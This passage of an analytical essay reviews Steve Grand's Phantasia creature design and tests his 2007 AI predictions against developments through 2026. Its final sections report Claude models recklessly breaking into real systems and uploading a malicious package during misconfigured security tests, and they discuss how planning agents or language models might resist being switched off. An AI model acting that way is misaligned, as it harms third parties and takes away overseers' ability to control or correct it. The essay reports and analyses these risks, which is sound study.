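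The lock also has a close precedent in adaptive resonance theory, which Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg developed in the 1980s to let a network learn quickly without overwriting what it has already learned. When no existing cell matches a pattern closely enough, their networks can assign it a new cell after a single presentation. Both designs need a rule for what counts as close enough. A rule that is too loose would group the first cat a creature sees with dogs, while one that is too strict would treat every new view of the same dog as a new kind of animal. Grand admits that he doesn't yet have a good way to combine one-shot learning with categories based on what objects do as well as how they look.

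### EXEC and imagination

A map near the top of the hierarchy, EXEC, comes closest to the imagination that norns lacked. It learns which state tends to follow when the creature takes a particular action in a particular state. Suppose a phantasian has learned three such steps on separate occasions:

behind a closed gate + push → gate open

gate open + walk → beside a mushroom

beside a mushroom + bite → less hungry

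It could then join them into a plan without having carried out the whole sequence. EXEC would rehearse the steps internally, and the affect layers would estimate how each imagined state would feel.

Anthony Dickinson, one of the psychologists who called norns "habit machines", helped develop a test that could show whether EXEC works this way. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, then make it ill after it eats the same food somewhere else. Back at the lever, a rat acting from habit keeps pressing at first, while one that represents the result of pressing tends to cut back immediately. Grand could run the same test with a gate and a poisonous mushroom, but he doesn't seem to have published anything like it.

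Phantasians have no episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. A phantasian may know that pushing opens gates, but it can't recall pushing this one yesterday. In his larger theory, Grand describes the conscious mind as moving between "the possible futures and the remembered past", but his design supplies only the futures. The lack of episodic memory may also make phantasians worse at imagining those futures. In 2007, Demis Hassabis and colleagues found that most of the patients they tested with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for episodic memory, also struggled to imagine new scenes in coherent detail.

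### Does one mapping work in both directions?

Grand was surprised to find that he could use the same mapping both up and down the hierarchy. If a certain pattern of states in the lower maps means that the higher map is in state A, the higher map can reach A by sending that pattern down as a set of goals.

A simple robot arm shows where this breaks down. Its upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long, its shoulder is at (0, 0), and its elbow bends both ways. Two postures put the hand at the same point:

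shoulder 0°, elbow +90° → hand at (30, 30)

shoulder 90°, elbow −90° → hand at (30, 30)

Going up is easy, because each posture gives exactly one hand position. Going down is harder, because two postures reach the goal (30, 30). Averaging them gives a shoulder angle of 45° and an elbow angle of 0°, which straightens the arm and puts the hand at about (42, 42), nearly 18 cm too far away.

Grand's system can avoid the average by giving each posture its own cell. Each cell's mapping then works both ways, but the map now represents postures rather than hand positions, and the system needs a way to choose between the two cells. A sensible rule would pick the posture closest to the current one. Phantasia already has a similar rule for gaze. Looking 30° to the right could mean turning the eyes by 30°, the head by 30° or each by 15°, and the order in which the eyes and head tire determines which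 combination is used. So the mapping can be the same in both directions only where each state corresponds to one pattern below it, and elsewhere the design needs a further rule for choosing.

### Two related theories

Much of the servo hierarchy appears in the work of William Powers, an American control theorist. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that animals control what they perceive more than how they move. A driver in a gusty wind steers differently on every trip but keeps the same view of the lane. In Powers's theory, as in Grand's, perceptions combine into more abstract ones at higher levels, and each level sets the goals of the level below. Powers also proposed that imagination occurs when a goal signal loops back and replaces a perception.

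Grand's main additions are the maps, which can hold an indirect route to a goal, and the affect layers, which give each state a value. His design lacks the quantitative testing behind perceptual control theory. Powers and his followers asked people to keep a cursor on a target while a computer disturbed it, and their simple models reproduced the hand movements closely.

In active inference, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, the brain is also a two-way hierarchy. It constantly predicts its own sensory signals. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it true, so reaching for a cup begins with a prediction that the arm is already moving. A goal is therefore a kind of expectation. Grand instead puts beliefs in one layer of a map and goals in another, which makes it easier to see what a creature is trying to do.

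The main thing his design lacks by comparison is a principled way of handling uncertainty. Suppose the senses put an object at 10° with a variance of 1, and memory puts it at 14° with a variance of 3. If the errors are independent, weighting each by its reliability gives:

(10/1 + 14/3) ÷ (1/1 + 1/3) = 11°

Grand's maps do pass on numbers for the strength and "tightness" of the peak of activity as well as its position, but he gives no comparable rule for combining them. Sending only the peak also discards alternatives. If a mushroom might be behind either of two trees, a single peak can represent one tree or an empty spot between them, but not both possible locations of the mushroom. Grand simplified this because he thought sending the full pattern would need a supercomputer, and he says the result is mostly good enough.

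### What the system did in 2014

Grand's 2014 work diary is the most detailed evidence of what the design could do. On 14 February, his test creature, Gloop, looked at him when he flashed a light. Two weeks later, Gloop had 69 maps and was "sort of" chasing Grand and some beach balls. By 10 June, it could follow a ball all the way round, turning its eyes, head and body as needed. These results support the servo hierarchy, because Gloop had to coordinate the three movements while keeping its balance. They provide little evidence about learning, most of which Grand had switched off in February.

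Getting Gloop to walk around obstacles took much longer. Grand gave the creature an obstacle map with 4,096 neurons, which was supposed to fill up as it glanced about. By August Gloop was finding reasonable routes, but errors and delays in its eye and head movements put obstacles on the map that weren't there. Grand also worried that a home computer couldn't update the brain fast enough to stop Gloop from walking into walls. He took a shortcut, collecting several distances around the point of gaze at once and converting them into map positions with ordinary code. Three days later he reported that Gloop fell over far less often.

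In September Gloop learned to tell objects apart, including blue balls from green ones. By the middle of the month it could also remember where it had seen them and plan a route back, "most of the time". This is the most impressive result, since it combines learned recognition, memory and planning, but Grand didn't report the number of trials or the success rate.

The rest of the year went less well. He had hoped that Gloop could organise a map of its whole territory by recognising patterns of landmarks, but he had to add dead reckoning, which tracks position by adding up movements. He then spent almost two months trying to make maps organise themselves around which state leads to which. In December he wrote that he had been through eight or nine ideas. It was hard to cluster similar states together while keeping neighbouring ones distinct enough to lead to different results. The problem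 affected EXEC, the part of the design closest to imagination, because EXEC depends on knowledge of which state leads to which.

Grand appears to have published no benchmark results since then, and nobody else seems to have tested the creatures. Phantasia's *Biology* (2024) calls them "far more complex than any other artificial life form yet created", but offers no measure of complexity or comparison with other systems. According to a list of fixes on Phantasia's *Project Dashboard*, the software had not always linked a feeling to the action that most likely caused it. A creature with that fault could learn to value the wrong action, even if the rest of its brain worked well.

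### How general, and how emergent?

In keeping with his unity hypothesis, Grand wanted all of Phantasia's maps to follow one scheme, and to a large extent they did. Gaze, posture and walking all used the same arrangement of current states and goals, and in September 2014 he merged two kinds of map into one general-purpose kind.

The obstacle map resembled a planning map, a spatial memory and a gaze map, but differed too much from each to be a version of it. In August, on the seventh attempt, Grand complained that it didn't fit the general scheme, and that he wasn't sure whether the problem lay more with the map or the scheme. He had already noticed in February that the two-way mapping he used for gaze didn't seem to work for converting directions relative to the body into compass directions. These problems don't refute the idea of a common design, since real brain regions also differ, and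 a slow computer caused some of the trouble. But each special map brings Phantasia closer to a collection of separate solutions, which Grand had hoped to avoid.

Grand also wrote much more of the brain by hand than the phrase "bottom-up" suggests. According to the genetics lesson on the Phantasia site, ordinary program code defines how a single neuron works, while genes define the circuit that connects the neurons. Grand wrote a phantasian's 803 genes himself, and he doesn't expect them to evolve much, because the creatures live too long and have too few offspring. Some genes contain small programs for the maps, which he described in 2014 as equivalent to short snippets of code. Others supply instincts that organise a map before the creature has learned anything.

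Other behaviour does emerge. Grand couldn't predict how Gloop would arrange the objects it learned to recognise, and no animation determines where a phantasian puts its feet. Its route to a remembered ball depends on what it has seen and the obstacles it has found. In this respect the phantasians go further than the norns. Grand also says the creatures have become so complex that he no longer understands much of what their genes do. That is weaker evidence of emergence, because programmers lose track of large conventional programs too.

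## Grand's judgement of mainstream AI and how it has held up (2007–2026)

Grand gave Nason his fullest forecast for AI in August 2007. He thought it "very unlikely, but possible" that human-level machines would arrive early in the century, as some futurists were predicting. He believed the field's existing methods wouldn't work, even on faster computers. He thought AI needed a breakthrough and expected it to come from computational neuroscience, the study of brains through computer models. He saw no reason why a human-level machine would quickly surpass people, and he called warnings about machines enslaving humanity "sensationalist nonsense".

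Grand compared AI research to trying to reach the moon by jumping. Someone who jumps twice as high each year seems to be making rapid progress, but reaching the moon requires a different method of propulsion. Grand's comparison only works if AI's methods have a limit, as legs do, so he needed to show that they did. Without a limit, a person who could jump half a metre and doubled the height every year would pass the moon after 30 years.

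### Soft and hard AI

Grand bases his case for a limit on a distinction between soft AI, which automates tasks that people use intelligence to do, and hard AI, which tries to build something that is itself intelligent. People need intelligence to do arithmetic, but nobody calls a pocket calculator intelligent for doing it. Grand thought AI's successes up to 2007 were mostly soft AI, and that more of them would not produce a mind.

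Grand told Salon that the field had split into two camps, each convinced that it had found the magic machine. One camp believed in the digital computer, and the other believed in the neuron and expected that simply putting enough brain cells together would produce intelligence. In his 2007 essay, Grand complained that Alan Turing's early success with automated reasoning had overshadowed Turing's more promising ideas about networks and self-organisation.

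By 2025 Grand was just as unhappy with the people who work on networks. In the thread that foggygoofball started, he wrote that most of them picture a "brain in a vat", as if intelligence could exist without a body or surroundings. In a lesson on the Phantasia site, he recalled a workshop on general AI where different people proposed Bayesian statistics, holography and evolution as the answer. He accepts that much intelligent behaviour may be Bayesian, meaning it weighs evidence by the rules of probability, but he thinks calling it Bayesian describes intelligence about as well as "very big" describes America.

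Grand thinks the hard problems are the ones animals solve without apparent effort. In March 2014 he was trying to get Gloop to approach an object. Gloop had to choose a speed that suited its mood, avoid obstacles, stop at a sensible distance and face the front of the object, which might be moving. He wrote in his diary that people nevertheless expected AI to overtake humans any day. A year or two later he told How We Get To Next that chess was trivial compared with sitting on a chair. His example of real intelligence was carrying empty boxes to a dumpster on a windy day and shifting them so that the wind pressed them against his chest.

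The roboticist Hans Moravec had made much the same observation in 1988, and it has held up well. But Grand draws a stronger conclusion, describing abstract thought as the tip of an iceberg, which cannot stay afloat without the bodily skills underneath. The systems built since then have tested this prediction.

### What the jumpers achieved

Those systems are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text, usually with further training that rewards good answers. In October 2026 one of them overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had relied on. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no choices, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of n choices takes 2ⁿ steps, and according to the hypothesis, every method must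 take time that grows exponentially with n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives a method that takes less than exponential time. An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

The Remote Labor Index, which covers more ordinary work, measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The model still fell short of human professionals on most projects, but its score is hard to reconcile with Grand's claim that the trends of 2007 would not continue because the methods behind them would fail.

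Grand could reply that the methods changed. Doug Burger, host of Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026), points to the transformer, a 2017 network design that processes text in parallel far more easily than its predecessors. The transformer was a real advance, although the standard way of training such networks dates from the 1980s. But it came from computer science and owed little to new discoveries about the brain. It also produced systems that are bottom-up in Grand's own sense, because engineers specify simple units and a learning rule, and nobody writes the rules for proving a theorem or finishing a freelance project.

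Grand was partly right about computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a standard measure of a language model's prediction error falls steadily as the amount of computation used in training grows:

error ∝ computation^−0.05

Ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). More computing power therefore brought gains without a new theory of intelligence. But Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated recent progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, fewer than outsiders had tended to assume. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Computing power also limited Grand, who simplified the signals between Phantasia's maps because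 he had no supercomputer.

Grand's claim that a human-level machine would not race ahead has not been fully tested, but the early evidence is against it. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. AI is already speeding up its own development, although the pace could level off after a single doubling, and much research isn't well specified.

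Grand told Nason that people who expect a runaway misunderstand learning. He may have been thinking of his earlier remark to Salon that an intelligent machine has to start as a baby, and that even Einstein took five years to learn to tie his shoelaces. But in the same interview he pointed out that information can be copied. Even if one machine needs five years to grow up, its makers can copy the result in minutes.

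### Is anybody home?

Grand can call all these achievements soft AI, because proving theorems and completing freelance jobs are tasks that people use intelligence to do. But if he counts every such success as soft, no performance could ever count against him. The distinction is useful only if something other than success at such tasks separates the two kinds of machine. His theory suggests looking for an internal model, lasting learning from few examples, and skill with a body.

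In his Phantasia lesson, Grand described asking ChatGPT what a brain does. It called the brain the body's command centre. He thought this was a pretty good answer but basically copied from thousands of people, and he concluded that there was "nobody home". Copying can't explain the 3-SAT algorithm, because there was none like it to copy.

"Nobody home" is also an odd choice of words. Grand was using Daniel Dennett's image of the Cartesian theatre, an imaginary place in the head where a little person watches experience go by. Dennett's point was that nobody has one, so an empty theatre doesn't distinguish ChatGPT from a human being. Hammond (2026), in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, argues the opposite, that Claude and ChatGPT have subjective experiences, although he begins by warning that people are quick to see agency where there is none. Grand had told Nason that simulated neurons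 could be conscious, so his objection to language models has to be about how the network is organised rather than the fact that it is simulated.

Researchers can examine that organisation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a Claude model writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in that word. The model had represented a word before writing it and arranged the rest of the line to reach it, which a norn could not do.

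Choosing a rhyme is much simpler than simulating a world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a model had learned to predict orbits without learning the law that produces them. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets until it predicted their paths accurately, then adapted it to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter. The formulas that best fitted the model's answers looked nothing like this law, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

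This result also matters for Grand's own theory, in which he argues that brains simulate the world because they need to predict. Vafa's network predicted well without a simulation it could reuse for a closely related question. Together, the two experiments suggest that language models have internal models of some things, but that accurate prediction alone is poor evidence of how deep those internal models are.

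### Shoelaces, stairs and a million cats

Other researchers have deliberately built internal models into machines that act. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns to predict how its actions will change its surroundings and what reward will follow. It practises on sequences it imagines. Using the same settings throughout, it learned more than 150 tasks, and it found diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Reward and imagined practice play roughly the roles that Grand gives to the affect layers and EXEC in Phantasia.

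Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) applies the idea to robots. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, it compares the present scene with a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible actions and starts on the most promising one. It then repeats the process from the new scene. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of trials. The system is a servo of the kind Grand describes, except that it uses an internal model instead of subtraction, and it came from the mainstream field he accuses of ignoring bodies.

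Grand also proposed a test, telling How We Get To Next that AI will be solved when a machine not designed for the task can learn to tie its own shoelaces. In 2024 Google DeepMind's ALOHA Unleashed project trained a pair of general-purpose robot arms to tie the laces on a shoe, and used the same method to teach them to hang up shirts. The arms passed Grand's test on a loose reading, but they learned from thousands of human demonstrations of lace-tying, and Grand clearly meant a machine that picks up the skill more as a child does.

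His criticism remains strongest on lasting learning from few examples. Posting as steve, he wrote in 2025 that people don't need to see a million cats before they can recognise another, unlike "today's so-called AI". This is too sweeping, since a language model can use a new word after reading one definition. In 2020 OpenAI researchers told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" meant to jump up and down very fast, and it used the word correctly in a sentence. But the connections inside the network didn't change, so the model didn't retain the word once the definition was no longer in its input. It had also needed an enormous amount of training text before it could learn so quickly.

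Burger illustrates the difference with an example he remembers from Jeff Hawkins's *On Intelligence*. A man repairs a basement step that has always been a few inches off. He stumbles the next time down, but by the third or fourth time he walks normally. Subutai Ahmad of Numenta, the company Hawkins started in 2005, told Microsoft Research that a brain can make such a change without disturbing everything else it knows, and that today's AI models are very different in this respect. Grand's locking cells are an attempt at the same ability.

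### The breakthrough from neuroscience

Numenta is probably the best-known test of Grand's prediction that the answer would come from the brain. Ahmad said that nobody there expected the work to take this long. After two decades of studying neuroscience, the company is trying to make existing AI more efficient by using the brain's energy-saving methods. That aim is valuable, but it would improve mainstream AI rather than replace it.

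A more direct rival is Monty, which Niels Leadholm and colleagues describe in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025). It came out of a project that began at Numenta. Monty moves a sensor over household objects, builds a three-dimensional model of each, and identifies an object and its orientation at the same time. This avoids the problem that a tilted banana posed for Lucy's standard view. Monty also learns new objects quickly without losing old ones. But its results so far are limited to perceiving objects, and it has nothing like a language model's range.

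Stephen Grossberg, whose networks anticipated Grand's locking cells, has also criticised current AI. According to Boston University, his book *Your Creative Brain and AI* contrasts biological networks with deep learning and ChatGPT and highlights the limits of the artificial ones. Other researchers are copying a brain's wiring rather than looking for its principles. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* relays an announcement that Eon Systems had placed an emulated fly brain in a virtual environment and observed several behaviours. The experiment fits Grand's belief in building complete creatures, but a copied circuit can work without anyone understanding why.

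In 2007 Grand expected someone to find the decisive idea soon, probably through a lucky hunch. Someone may still find it, but AI has advanced much further without it than he thought possible.

### Does intelligence bring tolerance?

Grand's optimism about the danger from machines rests on his claim, made to Nason, that humans grow more accepting of other people, races and species as they become smarter. "Conquering and enslaving is what stupid people do," he said. There are exceptions in history, such as Hermann Göring, who scored 138 on an IQ test given to the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford found in 2016 that Americans of higher and lower cognitive ability were about equally prejudiced, but against different groups.

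Even a reliable link between intelligence and safety in humans might not carry over to machines. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end, and a planner can be excellent at this whatever the end is. He also argued that capable machines with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. His first claim is about what is possible and doesn't show that a hostile machine is likely, but it means Grand cannot conclude that a machine will be safe just because it is intelligent.

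Grand's own designs support Bostrom here. In Phantasia, one part of a map finds routes while the affect layer determines which destinations are worth reaching. Changing what a creature finds pleasant would leave its ability to plan intact. Grand also told Salon that the makers of intelligent machines would tune the machines' emotions to suit the job. If makers can tune a machine's goals separately from its intelligence, they can also tune those goals badly.

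The incidents of 2026 show a less dramatic danger than conquest. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly carried on with their tasks. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson admitting that Meta's Muse Spark model had also exploited a vulnerability in another company.

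None of these models was trying to rule anyone, so the incidents don't refute Grand's dismissal of machine domination. He could also say that the models weren't truly intelligent. But then his argument about intelligence and tolerance gives no reason to think them safe, because a program can break into a company's computers whether or not it counts as intelligent. On deliberate misuse, he told Salon that bad people can do bad things with anything, and that even spoons have military applications. But unlike a spoon, an AI model can look for a way into a network while nobody is supervising it.

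### Would drives make a machine safer?

Grand thinks that a machine with emotions would be no more alarming than another species. He told Salon that if someone discovered a new monkey in Borneo, the newspapers wouldn't ask whether monkeys were about to take over the world. His model for an intelligent car is a horse, which knows its way home and tries not to knock people over. He argued that human strife comes largely from envy, and that a machine that enjoyed its work would have nobody to envy.

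Grand's design suggests that the particular drives in his creatures would limit the harm they could do, though he doesn't appear to have argued this himself. Most of a phantasian's drives have a comfort zone. Suppose its discomfort is (x − 50)², where x is the amount of food in its body. At x = 50 the discomfort is zero, and eating more increases it. A machine that scores one point for every unit of food it collects can always score more by collecting more. Competing drives help too, since a creature that also needs rest and company is less likely to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences.

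The protection weakens once the creature can plan. If it has a 10% chance of losing its food tomorrow, and driving its neighbours away would cut that to 1%, even a modest appetite gives it a reason to drive them away. The servo at the top of a phantasian's brain also has safety as a permanent goal, which could become a reason to resist being switched off. A language model has no built-in hunger or fear, but it may still resist being switched off if running longer helps it finish a task.

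Grand accepted that a really intelligent machine would have to be able to stop liking its work, and that it should be free, but "no freer than we are". He also thought people would owe machines with feelings the same rights as other living things. Such rights would make the obvious safety measures, such as retuning a machine's emotions or switching it off, much harder to justify. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger went further, according to How We Get To Next, and argued that people should stop building artificially intelligent robots altogether because they might add to the world's suffering.
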